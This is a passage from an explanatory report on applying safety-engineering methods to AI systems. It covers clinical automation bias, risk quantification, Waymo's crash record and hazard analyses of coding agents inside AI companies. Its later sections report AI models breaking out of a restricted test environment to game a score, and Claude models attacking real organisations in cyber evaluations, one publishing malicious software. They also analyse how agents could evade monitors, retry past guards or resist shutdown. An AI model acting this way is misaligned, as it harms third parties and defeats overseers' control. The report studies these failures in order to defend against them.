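The car already had a stronger safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking system. Volvo simulated it in 20 variations of the crash, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. Uber had switched the system off because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Engineers solved both problems after the crash. Uber also restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

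The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing factors. Those failings matter more to anyone planning another test, because a replacement operator would have had the same dull task, the same uninformative tablet and almost no supervision.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors who use AI advice usually have more than a few seconds to think, but they make similar mistakes. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to.

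The clearest figures are for errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

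A real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose doctors' trust quickly, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice. Rarer errors might also be harder to catch. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation in breast imaging, also found that more training protected doctors, but its sample was small and the doctors worked from written descriptions instead of images.

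*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but wrong advice made decisions less accurate than they were without AI. An AI's explanation of its reasoning does not reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more. People also defer more when advice is hard to check, which is a concern for the sepsis alarm because a blood culture can take two days.

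How a hospital presents the advice may matter as much as the advice's quality. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a patient, and concluded that its value may depend on how it fits into the doctors' reasoning. A hospital could test its own arrangement with recorded cases in which an infant had sepsis but the model raised no alert. If clinicians miss more of these infants with the model's screen than without it, the difference is the error of omission that the mammogram experiment did not cover.

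### Which steps carry over

Identifying losses and hazards works almost the same way for a learned component, because untreated sepsis is equally dangerous whether an engineer wrote the sepsis alarm's rules or the alarm learned them from data. The control structure still works too, as long as the analyst includes the people who choose the data, train the model and decide when to replace it.

The four types of unsafe control action also still apply, because they concern the command a controller gives, not how it decides. Engineers can sometimes prove that a written program will never give a certain command in a certain situation. Analysts lose that ability with a learned component, so it is safer to assume that the component might give the command unless something outside the model prevents it. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, likewise holds that the steps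 map clearly onto engineered parts but must be reinterpreted for trained ones.

Learned behaviour weakens the search for causes more than any other part of the analysis. An analyst can still explain a missing diagnosis, a late test result or a misled doctor, but can often trace the model's own errors only as far as the data or the training, and nobody can write the missing rule into the weights. So the requirement for such an error has to be a test (AMLAS has a stage for these), a limit on where people use the model, or a guard around it. It also needs an expiry date, since each retraining can invalidate the test results.

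Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) has the same gap. A team can enter "wrong output" as a failure mode and trace its effects through the ward, as Mercolli and colleagues did for tumour scans. But the team can write little in the column for causes, and its occurrence score becomes less reliable the more the infants now on the ward differ from those in the test records.

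## Can the risk of an AI component be stated as a number?

An FMEA occurrence score is a rough substitute for a probability, and some engineers would prefer an actual probability. Whether they can credibly estimate one for an AI component depends largely on how common the harm is. A hospital can count the sepsis cases its model misses, but no company can test a car or chatbot long enough to measure how often the rarest disasters happen.

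### What numbers offer

A number lets a regulator set a limit. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, cite this limit and want regulators and developers to be able to set similar ones for AI. They also argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than vague ones. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cybercrime by 10 and the damage stays flat, its makers have to explain why, whereas almost any outcome could fit a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

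Stating a risk as a number also exposes the assumptions behind it. The first calculation in the sepsis fault tree multiplied two probabilities as if the model and the clinician were independent, and anyone who reads the multiplication can object to that assumption. The same assumption is harder to notice in a claim that the alarm "adds a strong second layer of protection".

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) adds that numbers help to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, because a designer has to weigh the cost of each extra safety measure against the risk it removes. Ashmore found that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

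Khlaaf's objection that software does not fail at random applies to such measurements too. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, answered this objection in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They accept that a program is either right or wrong for each input, but argue that inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so errors still occur at some rate. That rate depends on both the program and its surroundings, so a sepsis model that misses few cases in Utrecht may miss more in another hospital.

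### The reactor safety study of 1975

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. It had no record of meltdowns to count. It therefore spent three years and $3 million on a study that used fault trees to combine the probabilities of equipment failures. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the study with Saul Levine, a member of the commission's staff. (Jens Rasmussen, who described the drift towards the safety boundary, was a different person.)

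The data were thin, but the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with great assurance. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an outside panel praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The panel also objected that the summary was soothing in tone and ignored the uncertainty. The commission disavowed the summary in 1979.

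Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had listed small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of a possible meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. Official inquiries then called for more risk assessment of this kind, and by 1982 the NRC was using it to review licences and decide what to inspect. The NRC now combines calculated probabilities with engineers' judgement.

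It is still unclear how wrong the original figures were. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on work by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that they were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, and a single accident cannot settle the matter. The original study did better at identifying the important causes. A ranking is more robust than a total because the order stays the same even if every estimate is three times too low.

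### The Space Shuttle estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman found a much larger disagreement when he helped investigate the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

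The estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as much.

| Source | Estimated chance that the main engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own estimate from test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He assumed at least one more unexpected serious failure in the next 250,000 seconds. A flight uses each engine for about 500 seconds, which gives a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per flight.

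Management's figure had no such basis. NASA had argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". It had stated a wish as if it were a measurement, which is the danger that critics of risk numbers have in mind.

Yet using numbers also made the mistake visible. Managers and engineers could all have agreed that a disaster was "very unlikely", but their estimates differed a thousandfold, so at least one group was badly wrong. The Shuttle flew 135 missions, and NASA lost two of them, or 1 in 68. If management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

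### How much trouble-free operation a claim needs

Feynman could roughly estimate the failure rate because the engines had failed several times. For a system that has never failed, an engineer can only ask how high the failure rate could be, given that no one has seen it fail.

Suppose that a car has a fatal crash with probability *r* in each mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is

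(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the developer needs a record so long that a car with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of matching it. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln(20) ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

So the trouble-free distance must be about three divided by the claimed rate. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses an equivalent formula. The first two rows of the table use its figures for American drivers in 2013.

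| Claimed limit | Trouble-free operation needed |
|---|---|
| 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A thousand machines running without a break would take about 340 years to reach three billion hours.

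These figures are minimums, because they assume that nothing goes wrong during the test miles. A single death raises the requirement in the second row from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. A safer car would have to drive even farther, because deaths would be rarer.

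Combining two programs would get around the problem only if they failed independently. If each failed once in about 30,000 hours, a period short enough to test, both would then fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can assume that separately written programs fail independently, and that testing for independence at such low rates would again take too long. Littlewood, a software reliability researcher at City University in London, likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are fairly modest.

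Common harms are much easier to measure. The Utrecht hospital had about 24 cases of late-onset sepsis a year. If the model misses about half of them, the hospital would need 96 cases, or four years of records, to measure the miss rate to within a fifth. The ward's equipment and patients would change over that time, but several hospitals could pool their cases to collect enough sooner.

### Waymo's record

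Waymo's cars have driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's second row requires. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo's own analysis compares this record with what human drivers would have done over the same distance. The counts in the table are derived from the percentages and differences Waymo published.

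| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 185 | About 1,026 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |

Chance does not explain gaps this large, so the remaining doubts concern the comparison. Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police reports and mileage in the areas where it operates. It adjusts for location and road type, but Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports that it cannot fully adjust for time of day. Waymo also applies a 32% correction to account for an estimated number of unreported injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be more than 70%. The cars often travel empty between rides, so there are fewer people on board who could be injured.

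An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, found much the same. The institute examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', so an average can hide differences between cities.

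Some critics object that the average human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, and say the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The objection matters for judging how good the driving software is, but much less to a city that wants to know whether robotaxis injure fewer people than the traffic they replace.

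The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over this distance. *Data*, a newspaper report on Waymo's Phoenix figures, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after being hit by another car. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include this one.

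The crash data in that report run only from June 2025 to May 2026, so Waymo's whole record includes at least one death. Even if that were the only death in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. With two deaths, the limit would be about 2.3. The true rate could therefore be far below the human average or well above it. The comparison is also imprecise, because the human average covers every kind of road, while Waymo's analysis excludes freeways. The 82% figure therefore doesn't reflect the problems at construction sites that led Waymo to pause its freeway rides.

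The fall in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, and alcohol cannot impair software. But the inference depends on a driverless car's fatal crashes resembling its other serious ones. The software could have a rare flaw that kills people in circumstances its cars have rarely encountered. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that totals like Waymo's can make such unusual cases seem less important.

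### What a software update does to the record

The formula also assumes that one unchanging system drove all the miles, but Waymo's total combines miles driven by different versions of its software over several years. Butler and Finelli explain that when engineers correct a program, they create a new one, so the old test results apply to its predecessor.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. Suppose the company had installed new software at the start of that period and nobody had died since. From those miles alone, Waymo could rule out only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average. To reach 275 million miles at the same pace, it would have to leave the software unchanged for about 16 months. That would itself be dangerous, because the company could not correct known faults.

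Engineers have tried to estimate a corrected program's reliability from the trend in its earlier versions. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to meet a typical requirement for aircraft. Finding the fault for the last correction would take about 340,000 years of testing.

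Most of the behaviour usually carries over from one software update to the next, so treating every update as a new driver is too strict. A developer can replay old journeys through the new software to check that it still handles them, but this cannot show how it behaves in situations the cars have never met. Deciding how much the old miles should count therefore takes judgement, especially after retraining.

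### Putting a number on cyber misuse

With a general-purpose model, the amount of harm also depends on what people decide to do with it. SaferAI and colleagues from other organisations have made one of the most detailed attempts to quantify this. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same basic form:

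expected damage per year = number of groups × attempts per group × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $500,000 in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 30 and the success rate to 7%, these three moderate increases together raise the expected damage to $126 million a year, about 2.5 times as much.

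The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using past incidents and published data. They divided each attack into steps that must all succeed, then multiplied together the probabilities that each step would succeed if the one before it had. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The problems came from two benchmarks, one of security competition puzzles and one of real software vulnerabilities.

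For one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their reasons, and revised their answers. This process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. A computer then drew thousands of values from the ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage.

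In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. A model that could solve every test problem would increase it further. No single factor explained the rise across the scenarios. Uncertainty generally grew with the AI's ability, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen the most capable models in use.

The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are a reason for caution. Expected damage fell in both. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop came from the procedure itself, because they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. In the one scenario where the researchers could compare them, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than 10 times as large as the simulated ones.

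Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but consider the models useful for comparing risks. Even the comparisons are uncertain, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on the simulated experts. The models also exaggerate the damage by assuming that attackers can get past an AI's safeguards and that defenders do not adapt. However, they may underestimate rare catastrophes and omit new kinds of attack. The models make it easy to see which missing facts matter, such as how often attacks fail. Such facts are scarce because many companies do not disclose breaches and attackers do not publish their attempts, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

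### Other proposals for AI

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also argues for numerical limits that take uncertainty into account. It recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. SaferAI's models use them too. An analyst can link several steps to a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, instead of treating the steps as independent. SaferAI left out some links for simplicity. For example, its models do not account for more groups attempting attacks when attacks become more likely to succeed.

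Wisakanto and colleagues have proposed a broader probabilistic risk assessment for AI, which the SaferAI methodology summarises. It divides the probability of a harmful scenario into three parts:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Analysts place the likelihood in a broad band and combine it with a band for severity. A band reflects weak evidence better than a precise figure does, but a safeguard that halved the risk might leave it in the same band. Rodriguez and colleagues avoid some of the guesswork by identifying the steps that use at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, then measuring how much AI reduces the resources those steps need.

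### Loss of control

Loss of control over AI is harder to quantify. Carlucci and colleagues considered this kind of modelling for AI agents that work inside the company that develops them, and rejected it. They defined loss of control as a state where people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They found no agreed way to divide the path to that state into quantifiable steps. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there is no past rate to use. Tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave are also too immature to give reliable figures.

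The lack of catastrophes is limited evidence that the risk is low. Four years without one would rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year (three divided by four), and even that assumes the AI systems stayed the same throughout.

SaferAI designed its method to cover loss of control as well, though it has tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. Its reply to the lack of data is that experts can give estimates with stated uncertainty, and that publishing them shows exactly where they disagree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the NRC relies on expert estimates for nuclear plants too. There is also a practical argument: a company that releases a model has already decided that the risk is tolerable, so declining to give a figure only hides its estimate. (The two camps overlap. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI is an author of both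 the cyber study and the paper by Carlucci and colleagues.)

The comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it looks. The reactor study also concerned an accident with no track record, but its analysts had some data on equipment failures and a settled design to apply it to, while experts on loss of control have neither. If those experts gave a range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, it would be better than no estimate only if everyone who repeated it included the whole range. The reactor study's executive summary shows how easily the uncertainty can be lost.

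Developers can still measure some of the parts. A company could plant harmful changes in its own code and count how many its monitors miss. If the monitors caught all 300 planted changes, the company could claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1% of changes of that kind. It could not assume the same rate for an AI agent trying to avoid detection, because the agent might hide its changes better than the testers did.

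## Can general-purpose models and agents be analysed this way?

An agent that hides its changes is a problem for hazard analysis as well as for statistics. Agents are AI models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or an email account and choosing each step based on the result of the last. A capable agent can look for a way around whatever keeps it from finishing its task, whereas the sepsis model may miss a sick infant but cannot look for a way around the limit on alarms.

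Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that safety is a property of the whole system, so AI companies should adopt the methods that other dangerous industries already use. Others reply that these methods assume no part of a system works against its design, and that a capable model pursuing a goal could defeat any design that depends on this assumption.

### What a test of the model leaves out

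In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue for the whole-system view. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on reckless drivers. AUC is the measure on which the sepsis model scored 0.73.

They class benchmark scores, resistance to odd inputs and alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) as properties of a component. Good results on these are necessary for safety but cannot establish it, because harm also depends on where and how people use the model. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when it told regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence for the new airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed.

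Kroll and colleagues say the same about filters and about second models that screen the first model's output, since these are components too. They also warn against treating a very large model as one simple part with no interactions to study, because that hides the many data sources and human choices that went into it.

They go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, or from systems that nobody has built yet, arguing that such questions draw attention away from real systems. This is harder to accept, because one of their own lessons from past disasters is that organisations underestimate risk when they cannot imagine what might go wrong, and safety engineers routinely analyse accidents that have never happened.

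### Khlaaf's bounded operating domain

Khlaaf also wants analysts to study whole systems, but argues that they can do so only after someone has defined the operating domain. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. A general-purpose model with no stated domain has so many uses, each with its own risks, that nobody can assess them all. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by certifying a particular design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

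Khlaaf would therefore require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The analyst describes each use by its field of application, the people involved, how harm could arise (such as through training data or the user interface), the protected groups it could affect, and the assets at stake.

Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, which describes what the system should do. For example, an alignment requirement for a self-driving car is that it should get into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake, speed up or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the alignment requirement every time and still endanger the people around it.

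Analysts have mostly studied models within a described domain, as Khlaaf recommends, whether or not they meant to follow that approach. Rismani and colleagues, for example, used a single storyboard. But describing a domain does not keep a model inside it. A hospital can confine the sepsis alarm by connecting it only to the ward's monitors. An agent that can run programs and reach the internet has no such physical limit, so how narrow its domain is depends on the controls that enforce it.

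### A part that works against the design

Khlaaf's distinction between safety and security also helps to explain the objection. Safety methods protect the surroundings from the system, while security methods protect the system from hostile surroundings. An agent that works around its controls falls between the two because the hostile party is inside the system. Khlaaf allows analysts to combine the methods by treating a security threat as a kind of hazard, but they must then drop the assumption that errors are accidental.

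The arithmetic changes too. Suppose, for illustration, that a guard program blocks 99% of harmful commands. If an agent gives a harmful command once, by mistake, the chance that it gets through is 1%. If the agent responds to each block by trying something different, and each attempt has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 attempts, this is 63%. The guard is as accurate as before, but the agent is now searching for the cases it misses.

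OpenAI's models carried out a search of this kind in July 2026. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an account by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the company was testing them in an environment with tightly restricted access to other systems, and that they broke out to try to get a high score without solving the task as intended. The restricted environment was a safeguard outside the model, which is the kind safety engineers usually recommend.

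### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied the whole-system view to an agent that writes software for the company that developed it. Such an agent can change the company's code and infrastructure, and possibly the programs that train and test later models. The researchers were most concerned that people could lose control of these. They set aside fault trees and FMEA because these methods trace accidents to failed parts, and HAZOP because it assumes a clear design intent and no adversary.

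No AI company has published enough detail for outsiders to analyse its actual controls. The researchers therefore described a generic company based on safety frameworks, risk reports, accounts of monitoring and current law. They assumed it already had substantial protections, including restricted access to its models, automated monitoring, human review of new code and limits on where agents could run programs. They then used three methods to look for the remaining hazards.

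#### STECA: duties without owners

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) comes from a 2015 MIT thesis by Fleming. Engineers use it before a detailed design exists, when they have only a concept of operations, which describes who will control what and how they will know whether it is working. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether controllers who share a task can coordinate.

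Carlucci and colleagues had to write the concept of operations from the public documents. Where the documents did not cover a governance question, the team recorded a gap instead of guessing. Their description had 15 controllers, and the first pass produced about 50 points about its completeness and consistency. In a second pass, they compared the requirements they had derived with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

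The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement but much less so about who was in charge. They described four duties without naming anyone to carry them out: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. They also named tools that enforce rules, such as a list of commands the agent may run, but nobody responsible for updating the rules. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, so they would not notice if many small exceptions gradually made the rules too loose.

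The last gap was that a named officer could expand a model's use inside the company before its full audit, but no named officer could restrict it. A hospital would have the same gap if it named a manager who could switch the sepsis alarm on early but nobody who could switch it off.

The researchers found that outsiders cannot check whether real companies have these people, who may exist without appearing in any public document.

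#### STPA: the right command, too late

The STPA had three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The agent appears twice in the control structure because the team and the engineer control it, and it controls the code. The researchers developed one of the eight hazards in detail, in which the safeguards no longer match what the model can do.

One unsafe control action was that the safety team stops the agent only after it has done harm. The researchers give two possible causes of the delay: the company's decision procedure may take too long, or the warning may wait in a queue before anyone sees it.

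The requirement that follows is an inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop the agent < time the agent needs to do harm

OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes in reviewing its internal coding agents' work, according to Carlucci and colleagues. Suppose a warning then waits 20 minutes for a person, who takes 15 minutes to decide what to do. The agent would stop after 65 minutes, which is soon enough if the harm takes two hours but too late if it takes 10 minutes. A more accurate monitor would not shorten this delay. A company could let the monitor pause the agent immediately and have people decide whether it may continue, though this would interrupt some harmless work.

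Some monitoring starts only after a session ends. This delay was small when agents handled short tasks, but some agents now work for hours or a whole day.

#### FRAM: safeguards that drift together

The researchers used FRAM, which traces how ordinary variations in work can combine, to ask whether good controls could weaken without anyone breaking a rule. They divided the work into six functions, such as writing code with the agent, monitoring it, and deciding whether to accept its changes, and found four patterns.

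| Pattern | How it develops |
|---|---|
| Safeguards drift together | Staff grant exceptions, switch off warnings that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same time |
| A new model arrives | The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitors still suit the old model |
| The agent's work becomes the standard | Its code and tests accumulate until people use them to judge its later code |
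| The explanation shapes the review | A reviewer reads the agent's account of a change and confirms it instead of judging the code independently |

Drift is dangerous because the same pressures act on every safeguard. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 harmful changes. If busy staff let each miss rate rise to 30%, all three miss 27 in 1,000. An auditor who examined only one safeguard would see its miss rate triple, but not that the system now misses 27 times as many harmful changes.

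A company could detect this kind of drift by tracking the number and age of the exceptions it has granted, how long it takes to act on a warning, and how much agent-written code each reviewer handles. Even a complete description of the safeguards would not reveal it.

The researchers dropped two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the protections they had assumed, and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. Reporting the dropped patterns makes the remaining four more credible.

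#### What the study could not establish

FRAM is meant to describe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe work as companies present it. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in a real company, and they did not rank the hazards because they had no data on frequency or severity. They accept that other analysts would draw different control structures. They also used language models to suggest many of the loss scenarios and patterns, and this may have influenced what they considered.

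They say that tests of the model alone would not have revealed their findings. That is true but unsurprising, because the findings concern staff, rules and delays. Comparing their list with one from an experienced security team would be a harder test.

The study's most important limit is that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that adapted its behaviour to avoid the monitors would violate this assumption, as the researchers acknowledge, so the objection about hostile parts still applies. Their four patterns can all occur without such an agent, which gives companies good reasons to examine their controls even if their models are well behaved. But the study does not show that the controls would hold against a badly behaved model.

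### A catalogue of causes of lost control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes the uncooperative agent in the analysis. It lists ways that people could lose control of an AI system, grouped by where in the control loop the problem arises: the controller's rules, the controller's model, the process containing the AI, the channels for commands and feedback, and delays. An analyst looking for loss scenarios can go through the list much as a HAZOP team goes through its guide words. Sean Fillingham worked on both this paper and the Carlucci study, so the two are not fully independent.

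One entry concerns a command to shut down an AI whose goals differ from those its designer intended. The AI obeys only if shutting down does not interfere with its own goals. In STAMP terms, the person in charge has a false model of the AI because they assume it has the goals its designer intended. In other, more ordinary entries, regulators may not have set a necessary safety constraint because the technology moved too fast, or the AI may work much faster than the person supervising it.

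Barrett and colleagues think STPA can handle such cases because analysts already apply it to organisations in which a chief executive directs thousands of people who collectively know far more than the executive and may deceive their superiors. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, since an AI may deceive faster and on a larger scale.

The catalogue covers only one simple arrangement, in which people control a system containing an AI during operation. It leaves out groups of agents, AI that modifies its own training, and systems with no single controller. The researchers did not compare it with other methods, and they leave open whether it can be used for AI far more capable than people. If such an AI were uncontrollable, no control structure would work, but they say the analysis could still be useful by showing designers that they should not build it.

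That reply requires the analysis to distinguish an AI that people can control from one they cannot. The two could have identical diagrams, each with an arrow labelled "shut down" leading from a person to the AI. An analyst following the catalogue would question the arrow, but only evidence about the AI can show whether the command would work.

### Limits on an agent's tools

Designers cannot directly repair an agent's goals, but they can restrict what it can do. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) derived such restrictions using steps adapted from STPA. Two of them, Hong and Kästner, also worked on the analysis of the hiking-trail app.

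Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending email. When the user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, but the email reveals what the appointment is for. Every tool has worked correctly, and the leak comes from using them together.

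The researchers begin with the people affected and what they value, such as privacy, and turn each value into a possible loss. They then write requirements and translate them into rules that a program can check. For example, an email must not contain event details that are private from its recipient, and after changing an event, the agent must email everyone attending it.

Each rule forbids an action, requires one, allows one without asking the user, or makes the agent ask first. Asking works only if the agent does it sparingly, because people who receive constant requests for approval stop reading them. A separate program would check every tool use before it happened, so enforcement would not depend on the agent following the rules.

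Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a program that examines every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is stronger protection than a guard that blocks 99% of harmful commands, because repeated attempts don't help an agent if every harmful sequence is blocked.

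The researchers tested a mathematical description of the agent and had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules. The protection also depends on someone labelling the data correctly, since a private appointment marked "public" would pass every check, and on the agent being unable to alter the checking program or its labels.

They chose an agent with one job because they consider it hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. For example, the coding agent's main tool runs programs, which can do almost anything, so a rule about which tool it may use next would exclude very little. The company would have to restrict what the programs can reach, such as particular files or networks.

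### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

Incidents at Anthropic provide evidence for both sides. The company tests its models' hacking ability by telling them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In four of these tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems instead. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was connected to the internet by mistake.

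The models responded differently to signs that their surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly describing the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran that part of the test.

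Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the three incidents then known as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this diagnosis, concluding that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had recklessly pursued the task. Anthropic is investigating its own products, but the revision went against its interests. It has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

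#### A reading in terms of control

Mylius points out that STPA can also help with systems already in use. Anthropic did not publish an STPA of the incidents, so the unsafe control actions in this table are an interpretation of its accounts. The last column shows how the objection about hostile parts applies to each remedy.

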